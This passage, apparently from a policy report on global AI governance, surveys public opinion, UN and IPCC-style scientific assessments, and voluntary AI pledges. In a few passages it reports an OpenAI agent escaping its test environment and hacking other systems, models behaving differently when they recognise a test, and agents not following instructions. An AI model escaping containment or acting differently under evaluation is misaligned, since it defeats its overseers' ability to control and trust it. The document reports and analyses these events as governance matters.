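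None of these pollsters described a treaty, including its costs and inspections, and asked people whether their country should ratify it. The polls are therefore much better evidence of support for domestic rules than for a binding agreement.

### China and other countries

The best recent comparison between countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Average agreement that "AI requires regulation" was well above the midpoint in all seven countries, and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

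They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology companies would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. The random variation lets researchers work out how much each feature adds to a proposal's popularity.

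Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, people chose the safety proposal an estimated 60% of the time. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large, or roughly 53% to 47% when the proposals differed on this point.

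The small average combines national differences that matter a great deal for a treaty. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The public therefore showed no preference for acting internationally in the United States and China, the two critical states for advanced AI. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety over innovation, but the result was not statistically significant.

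This is weak demand rather than opposition, since even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated them separately. People also favoured international rules more strongly for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace. When people must choose between international agreements, they seem to want serious ones. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in six countries, including China and the United States, in the summer of 2024. They varied how many countries would join an agreement, who would write it, how governments would enforce it and what it would cover. Broad membership had the largest effect, people in every country preferred the UN to write the agreement, and enforcement made an agreement more popular. The Council of Europe's convention has few signatories and no outside enforcement, so it resembles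 the agreements people liked less.

Mistrust between the United States and China extends to their citizens. In Li's parallel surveys, reported in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Americans and Chinese both trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. Inspections could make up for some of this mistrust, since each side could check on the other and would rely less on its promises. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, reports a survey in which students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. A campaign that relied on fear of extinction would have had little existing concern to draw on among these students.

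### What happens when people hear about the risks

Experiments can show whether information changes minds, which opinion polls can't. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

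The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was less certain. These changes are small, but participants saw only five headlines, far fewer than they would see in months of news. The extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which remained higher throughout. The article's main results concern beliefs about risk, so they do not establish that the headlines increased support for regulation or a treaty.

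Campaigners have looked for messages that people would act on. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which were the most and least compelling in each set. They report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about jobs and children did best and messages about human extinction did worst. The researchers argue that people avoid thinking about death and find runaway AI too abstract. However, the test did not measure whether anyone's views changed, and people are not always good judges of what would move them.

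It also took place before the AI incidents of 2026, which made the danger less abstract. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, whose members turned a dial to show their reactions to messages. The most effective message began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its restricted test environment and hacked other systems, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It turned to future catastrophes only after that. Conservatives and liberals both responded well. Focus groups are too small to give reliable effect sizes, but the result suggests that campaigners may not have to choose between present and future dangers.

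Longer exposure may have larger effects, at least on people who are new to the subject. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. After the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Attendees chose to come, and there was no comparison group, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public.

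Few experiments have measured support for international cooperation. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included one in a survey of 2,000 Americans, published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Randomly chosen groups read that the United States should stay ahead of China, that an arms race would be dangerous, or that all humanity shares an interest in AI. Those who read about the dangers of a race supported cooperation with China more strongly than higher spending on military AI. The other groups supported both about equally. The experiment is old, but it suggests that warnings about a race can shift opinion towards cooperation.

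### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them time with experts who disagree, and ask for recommendations. This gives a better idea than a survey of what people would want if they knew more, but it involves far fewer people.

In November 2023, the People's Panel on AI brought 11 members of the public to events around the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, and the panel called for a global body to govern AI. In early 2024, 60 randomly selected people in Belgium spent three weekends preparing advice on AI for their government, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU at the time. They wanted Europe to use AI, but cautiously.

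In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the technology company Meta organised a much larger exercise than the Harvard event, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots online. Unlike the Harvard audience, these participants came away more positive about AI's effects. They had discussed how chatbots should behave, while the Harvard audience had discussed extinction. Learning about AI can therefore shift opinion in either direction, depending on the choice of topic and speakers, and a company with AI products to sell, such as Meta, has an interest in that choice.

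None of these assemblies could bind a government. They are most useful where a government has promised in advance to respond to their recommendations, because citizens can then see which ones it rejected and why.

### How governments raise awareness

The oldest large programme is Finland's *Elements of AI*, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor launched in 2018. More than a million people have enrolled. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, went further and required companies that build or use AI to make sure their staff understand it. Such programmes mainly teach people what AI is and how to use it well, and enrolment figures do not measure whether students' views on regulation change. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who could answer three factual questions about AI were more supportive of regulation, but those people may have differed in other ways.

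Public incident reporting is a more direct way to inform people about danger. Since 2023, the OECD has run a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. It helps researchers and officials spot patterns, but because it relies on the press, most of its incidents have already reached some of the public. Legislative hearings can reveal new facts. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, he called for government licensing of powerful models, and newspapers around the world covered his testimony.

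Coverage of that kind did not create lasting interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. The Senate hearing, the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit all came before then. Searches are an imperfect measure of interest, but few other measures are available for events that reach a whole country at once and leave no unexposed group for comparison.

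The UN has the same difficulty measuring its influence. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the public as well as diplomats at the opening. He warned that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without consent, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). The meeting gave smaller countries a chance to speak, which may matter more than its effect on voters.

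### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supported building it.

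The call for a superintelligence ban had unusually varied signatories. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* listed the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This range makes it harder for either American party to dismiss the idea as the other party's.

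The statement did not by itself make AI a leading political issue. In December 2025, Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, and only 7% included AI. The statement may still have influenced politicians and journalists, or made later warnings easier to believe, but polls of the general public would not detect that.

### Attention in the summer and autumn of 2026

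Attention to AI rose quickly after the summer of 2026. The share of Americans who put it among their top five issues had risen four points in the eight months to August, to 11%. It then reached 16% in September and 21% in early October.

Several events fell within this period. News of the Hugging Face incident spread during the summer. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. An election campaign with arguments about data centres and jobs was also under way, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the incidents and resignations.

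Opinions changed much less than attention did. Support for more regulation rose from 60% in December to 66% in October. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The events of 2026 seem to have made many people care more about a view they already held.

AI still ranked far below inflation (which 61% of Americans put in their top five), jobs and healthcare. Even if everyone who put AI in their top five also wanted more regulation, they would make up only about a third of those who wanted it. This matters because politicians respond more to public opinion on issues that voters rank highly, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out. On other issues, well-organised interests have more room to get their way.

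### Did attention change votes or policy?

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first test of this in the United States. Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), observed that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a November analysis in the newsletter Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety had done well and the industry's had done poorly, and the newsletter thought strong legislation had become much more likely.

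Voters had their most direct say on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states to restrict them, and nearly all went against the industry. Opponents mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and pollution. The results show that AI can influence votes when it affects people's neighbourhoods, but they are weak evidence of demand for international limits on what AI systems can do.

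Any new law would still need President Trump's signature, and a treaty would be harder because it needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Democrats would therefore need Republican support. In September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But most Republicans agreed that AI was developing too fast (54%) and needed more regulation (61%).

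The parties could still reach an agreement, but this could become harder. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote in March 2026 that AI had not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. If one party champions AI safety and the other champions AI leadership, voters who have thought little about the subject may adopt their party's position. That has not happened yet in the United States, where 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

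### Could alarm make a treaty less likely?

Some critics worry that public alarm will speed up a race between countries, because people who believe AI is extremely powerful may conclude that their own side must have it first. President Trump has argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how such reasoning can lead every government to postpone or weaken its own rules to stay ahead, even while professing support for responsible AI. Some evidence suggests that the public reasons similarly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including China, found that those who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

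That survey found an association, and people may support military AI for many reasons. Other evidence suggests that people can fear a rival and still support cooperation. Sargent and colleagues found that 72% of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Those who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to want the US government to run advanced AI, but they were not clearly less likely to want a multinational partnership. Together with the 2018 experiment, this suggests that the content of a warning matters. People have a reason to go faster if they are warned that China might win, but a reason to negotiate if they are warned that the race itself is dangerous.

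A message that works at home can fail abroad. Amodei's essay called for cooperating with China to slow AI development while keeping American restrictions on selling China the most advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering" and confrontation, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Supporting the restrictions may have made the essay more acceptable to Americans who distrust China, but it made the warning easier for Beijing to treat as a tactic.

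Another objection is that alarm serves the leading AI companies. Talk of all-powerful systems makes their products sound valuable, and expensive safety rules could keep out smaller competitors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the first claim, because ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment in AI and the worry about it, in which case the worry did not cause the investment. The second claim raises a reasonable concern, which governments can address by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable systems. In any case, the companies have not won over the public, since 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

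Critics also fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that this does not happen with individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show whether such talk changes what institutions fund and regulate. Governments have limited staff and negotiations have limited agendas, so officials might neglect present harms even if voters do not.

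## Scientific assessments as a basis for shared understanding

Public concern can push governments to negotiate, but diplomats will struggle to agree on limits if they dispute whether the danger is real. Governments commission international scientific assessments partly to narrow such disputes. Experts from many countries review the existing research and tell their readers, who are mainly officials, what it has established, what remains uncertain and where the experts disagree.

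### How experts and governments agree on facts

In a scientific assessment, experts judge how well published studies support each claim, usually without doing experiments of their own, and revise their drafts in response to outside reviewers. Some assessments also give everyday words fixed meanings. In reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known body of this kind, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Officials from different countries can then debate what to do without also disputing what the wording means.

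Much depends on who picks a scientific assessment's authors and who approves its text. Governments that have approved every sentence will find it awkward to reject the findings later, but they can also strike out sentences they dislike. If the authors have the last word, they can write more bluntly, but no government has committed itself to the text.

Assessment bodies usually avoid recommending policy. Researchers can estimate how much a given cut in emissions would reduce warming, but they can't determine scientifically how much income a country should give up for it. Avoiding recommendations is also tactical, because a government that dislikes a recommendation has a motive to attack the findings behind it. When an assessment makes no recommendation, an oil exporter can accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet and still refuse to sell less oil.

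### The climate panel and the 1992 convention

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. A small group of scientists had been advising on climate since 1986, but governments had not chosen its members and mostly ignored it. American officials, who were divided over climate policy, wanted a body that governments would control. Public alarm was also growing. The United States had a severe drought that summer, and James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told a Senate committee that global warming had begun.

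The IPCC gave climate scientists, an epistemic community in Haas's sense, a formal route to ministers. Governments nominate authors and elect the bureau that chooses among the nominees. Governments then approve the summary line by line and by consensus, with the authors present to reject wording that contradicts the full report.

The first report was finished in August 1990, 21 months after the panel's first meeting. It stated with certainty that human emissions were adding to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and would cause warming. It predicted about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions kept growing, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. But it also said that the warming so far could be natural variation, and that scientists would probably need another decade or more to detect the human effect beyond doubt.

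The UN General Assembly opened climate treaty negotiations in December 1990, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its First Assessment Report. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, less than two years after the report, and began signing it at the Rio Earth Summit in June. They agreed on this worldwide treaty even though the report had not established that the observed warming was man-made. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had not waited for certainty about the ozone hole either.

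The General Assembly had already backed preparations for a climate convention in December 1989, before the report came out, but the report gave negotiators a common account of the problem. The rule against recommending policy was looser then, and the panel openly urged governments to begin talks. The panel's most practical contribution came later, when it wrote the common methods that countries use to count their emissions, which made it possible to compare one government's figures with another's.

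Countries that agreed on the science still disagreed on the remedy. The panel's scientists calculated that keeping carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require cutting human emissions by more than 60% immediately. The convention asked industrialised countries only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States had refused binding targets, and it never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which contained them.

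By 2021 the IPCC considered human influence on the climate unequivocal, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 60% higher than in 1990. Three decades of growing scientific agreement did not stop emissions from rising, though they might have risen further without the panel.

Government approval of scientific summaries has had both benefits and drawbacks. In 2014 governments removed charts from a summary because they grouped countries' emissions by income, which might have affected negotiations over who should cut emissions most. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report.

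### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for an assessment of advanced AI at their first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the work. He and his co-authors published an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

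The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, had an advisory panel to which 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content, so governments could comment through their nominees but could not delete a chart as they had in 2014.

The International AI Safety Report includes disagreements as well as shared findings. The sharpest disagreement was over loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. According to a passage from the 2025 edition, quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, some experts found this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it less likely but severe enough to deserve attention.

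The evidence had changed by the second edition. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio singled out the rise of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, at a session with ministers and officials in February 2026. He was particularly concerned that agents could use passwords, reach the internet and interact with one another with less human oversight. The 2026 edition also noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models before anyone had established how large the danger was, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

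### The UN panel and the vote on its members

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325. The United Nations traces the idea to the Global Digital Compact of 2024. That non-binding agreement led to a permanent institution within a year, though the panel has no power over states or companies.

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by two UN agencies and the UN's digital office. He submitted the names as a single list. The General Assembly normally accepts such lists without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection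 Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The objection is weak if taken literally, because the panel cannot regulate anything. But American officials could reasonably see an assessment as a first step toward binding rules, since governments adopted a climate treaty four years after founding the IPCC. Ukraine supported the panel but said the Russian member's links to a state-owned bank raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

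Two members are American and two are Chinese, so scientists from both critical states take part whatever their governments think. Eight come from African countries, most of which had joined none of the seven initiatives that the UN's advisory body examined.

### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. In the report, the Panel (2026) described a broad consensus and did not expect every member to endorse every point.

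The panel's central finding was that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it found growing evidence that some already do not.

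Control over AI is highly concentrated. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Companies produced 91% of notable new models in 2025. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work.

The panel also reported that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. The screening saved the sight of thousands because clinics were ready to treat them. But people have used AI to turn images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexualised deepfakes.

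Members stated where they could not reach firm conclusions. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from less than 1% extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel thought AI was making biological weapons easier to develop, but could not say how much this raised the risk of a deliberate pandemic. Unlike the IPCC, it did not rate its findings on a fixed scale of probabilities.

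Resolution 79/325 also excludes military matters from the panel's scope, so the panel did not address autonomous weapons or the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

The panel can issue short thematic briefs between reports. It published the first on 21 September, about the Hugging Face incident involving OpenAI's agents, which happened in July according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). The panel found that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. But it did not predict a severe loss of control, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). A comprehensive report will follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

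### Independence, speed and legitimacy

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | A bureau that governments elect | The chair, with national nominees as advisers | The Secretary-General, with the Assembly's approval |
| Who has the last word | Governments, on the summary | The authors | The panel |
| Time to first report | 21 months | 6 months (interim), 15 months (full) | 4 months (preliminary) |
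| Time between reports | 5 to 8 years | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |

Both AI bodies work without government approval, which makes them faster and leaves their authors freer. But it also means a government can ignore them without contradicting anything it has signed. The UN panel partly offsets this with a wider mandate, since 117 governments voted for its members, while only 29 countries nominated advisers to the 2026 safety report.

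Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. The panel repeatedly cites the report, including for one of the panel's main arguments, that governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Agreement between the two should therefore count as rather less than two independent judgements.

A scientific panel can be free from government control and still face questions about its independence. The UN panel's members have promised not to take instructions from anyone, but its secretariat depends partly on Germany, Japan, Spain and a philanthropic fund. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links can damage trust even if they don't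 affect the panel's findings. The panel's first brief was an unflattering account of an OpenAI failure, which is some evidence against favouritism.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that that brief treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected the company's legal liability. They also criticised the panel for being opaque. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating a panel, so she was not opposed to the idea. The panel recognised that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but considered the agents' behaviour more serious. Both accounts fit the known facts, but they suggest different remedies. Experts can therefore influence policy by choosing what to explain, even if they recommend nothing.

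Keeping description separate from recommendation also depends on how panel members act elsewhere. Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio told the UN Security Council that governments should license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He was entitled to his opinion, but a government that opposes licensing now has a reason to distrust the panel's findings.

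### Do the findings last long enough?

An assessment of AI can go out of date before ministers discuss it. In July the UN panel cited research showing that the length of software task AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, which implies growth of between 3.3 and 8 times a year. Less than five months later, in November, METR, which developed the measure, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That implies growth of about 10 times a year, faster than the top of the panel's range.

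The panel expected its figures to go out of date and described some of them as a minimum for what newer systems could do. Findings about institutions go out of date more slowly, because a new model does not change who designs the safety tests or which countries own the computers. These facts also matter more to a treaty than the latest test score. Governments could also ask the panel for measurement methods, as climate negotiators did for emissions, and update the figures themselves.

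### When experts disagree about catastrophe

Climate scientists in 1990 disagreed about how fast the planet would warm, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's whole range of projected warming was above zero. AI experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI at all, which is harder for negotiators to work with.

How much expert disagreement about the risk matters depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a safety rule would cost the world 1 unit and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. The rule is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%, since half of 0.2% of 1,000 is 1. Experts who find loss of control implausible might put the chance below that level and reject the rule, while those who find it likely would put it far above and support the rule. But a milder rule that cost a hundredth as much and prevented a tenth as much harm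 would be worth having at any chance above 0.02%, so more of the sceptics could accept it. An assessment that narrows the range of estimates from both ends would therefore help most with expensive measures, such as a limit on capabilities.

### Facts and interests

The climate record supports Shaffer and Pollack's point about who should carry the burden, and some findings about AI could sharpen that argument. American officials can see from the 75% figure how much they could lose from a limit on computing power, while most other governments can see how much they depend on foreign systems. During the debate on the panel's membership, the Group of 77 developing countries and China wanted a fair role for developing countries, and China asked the panel to treat help with AI capacity as a core issue.

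These differences resurfaced in November 2026, when a General Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft resolution on AI governance that included support for the panel. The draft passed 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The EU and Britain, which had welcomed the panel in February, were among the critics. The EU saw the draft as an attempt to prejudge a separate UN process, so the vote is poor evidence of what governments think of the panel's science. It does show that governments can disagree about a scientific body's role without disputing its findings.

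### Have governments used the reports?

Scientists gained access to decision-makers quickly, but presenting a report to ministers does not mean it will change their decisions. The UN panel presented its findings to governments in Geneva within a week of publication, and Bengio addressed the Security Council in September. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*.

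The report's influence is better documented in California. In June 2025, an expert group convened by the state's governor published a report on advanced AI that drew on the International AI Safety Report, including its way of classifying risks. That September, the state legislature passed a law on advanced AI that cited the group's principles. The safety report therefore reached lawmakers, though only indirectly and in one state. It probably wasn't the reason they legislated, because they had already passed a stricter bill in August 2024, five months before the safety report's first full edition, and the governor had vetoed it.

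## Voluntary AI principles and pledges, and whether they were kept

Since 2019, governments and companies have adopted many voluntary texts on AI. Some set out broad principles, while others contain promises specific enough to check. Researchers have scored companies against several of these promises and found large differences between signatories. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have made some of the same promises compulsory, but no treaty has done so.

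### What the main texts ask for

| Text | Date | Who joined | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | May 2019 | 42 countries at first | Fair, transparent, secure and accountable AI |
| UNESCO recommendation | November 2021 | All 193 member states | Ethical impact assessments, and no social scoring or mass surveillance |
| G7 Hiroshima code | October 2023 | G7 governments, for companies to follow | Eleven safety and transparency measures |
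| Bletchley declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperation on the risks of advanced AI |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Published safety frameworks with limits on risk |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | About 60 signatories, without the US or UK | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Wider access to AI and its benefits |

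The OECD text contains five principles for people who build or use AI and five recommendations on national policy, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change. In June 2019 the G20, whose members include China, Russia and India, endorsed principles drawn from it. UNESCO's recommendation is much longer and in places stricter. For example, its members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring, in which a government grades people on their general behaviour.

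Later texts focused on the most capable systems and the companies that build them. Under the Hiroshima code, developers should test models before and after release, report their limitations and help users recognise AI-generated content. At Bletchley Park, governments agreed to study the risks together and asked for the scientific report that Bengio chairs.

The companies that signed in Seoul made the strongest pledge. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below that level, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

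Governments' support for the summit declarations has been uneven. China signed at Bletchley, did not sign the Seoul declaration, and signed again in Paris, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts in its history of British AI policy. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul but refused in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain also refused, complaining that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and neglected national security. The United States and Britain both signed in New Delhi, but the text was so general that neither had much to object to.

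Even the stronger declarations can be read in different ways. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that intergovernmental texts on AI regularly describe both its promise and its dangers. The Bletchley declaration, for instance, covers both "enormous global opportunities" and possible catastrophic harm. Governments that want faster development and governments that want stricter controls can both sign such a text and later quote the parts that support their position.

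### Have governments done what they agreed to?

Researchers have checked companies much more closely than governments. The OECD keeps a database of national AI policies, and its 2023 review, *The State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles Four Years On*, counted more than 50 national strategies and over 900 policy initiatives. But governments supply much of this information themselves, and a subsidy for AI start-ups and a law on accountability each count as one initiative. The figures therefore show that governments have been active on AI, but not that the principles changed what they did.

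UNESCO asks its members to report on their progress every four years. It also offers a readiness assessment that covers matters such as a country's data protection laws and technical skills. Dozens of governments have started or finished the assessment, but a government could do well on it and still break the recommendation. China adopted the recommendation, and its police use facial-recognition cameras heavily. People can disagree about whether this counts as mass surveillance, and UNESCO has no power to settle the question.

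The closest thing to an outside audit is an index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit. Its researchers use public sources to judge whether dozens of countries have endorsed and carried out the OECD principles and the UNESCO recommendation. A country's total score also covers human rights and public participation, so it does not measure compliance alone. A stricter audit would be difficult because the principles are imprecise.

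### The 2023 White House commitments

Companies have made more specific promises. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of weaknesses, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

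Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched documents that each of the 16 companies had published before the end of 2024, and gave a company a point for an indicator only if they found enough evidence that the company had met it.

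The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points). Apple scored lowest, at 13% (4 points), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. They earned about eight of a possible 48 points across the three indicators for this commitment. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any. Some of the other eleven hardly develop their own models, so the commitment did not suit them well.

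The six companies with the highest scores all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. These are nearly the same finding, because the six forum members were among the first seven signatories. They are large developers that have safety teams and regularly publish technical reports, which could explain their scores even if neither the forum nor the pledge had any effect.

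The original wording also made the pledge easy to keep. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company whose next model was slightly weaker than GPT-4, then the leading model, could sign without taking on any obligations for that model. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### What the Seoul signatories published

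The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the 20 signatories still had not published one nine months after the summit. All three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, were among the eight. They broke their promise, but they may still do safety testing, since Chinese companies must register public chatbots with a regulator at home.

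The other twelve companies published frameworks of varying quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Low scores are not surprising in such a young industry, since the criteria are demanding. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative, because it consists entirely of measures that at least one competitor had already adopted.

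These scores leave out the eight companies that published nothing. If each received a zero, the median for all 20 signatories would drop to between the second-lowest and third-lowest scores among the published frameworks.

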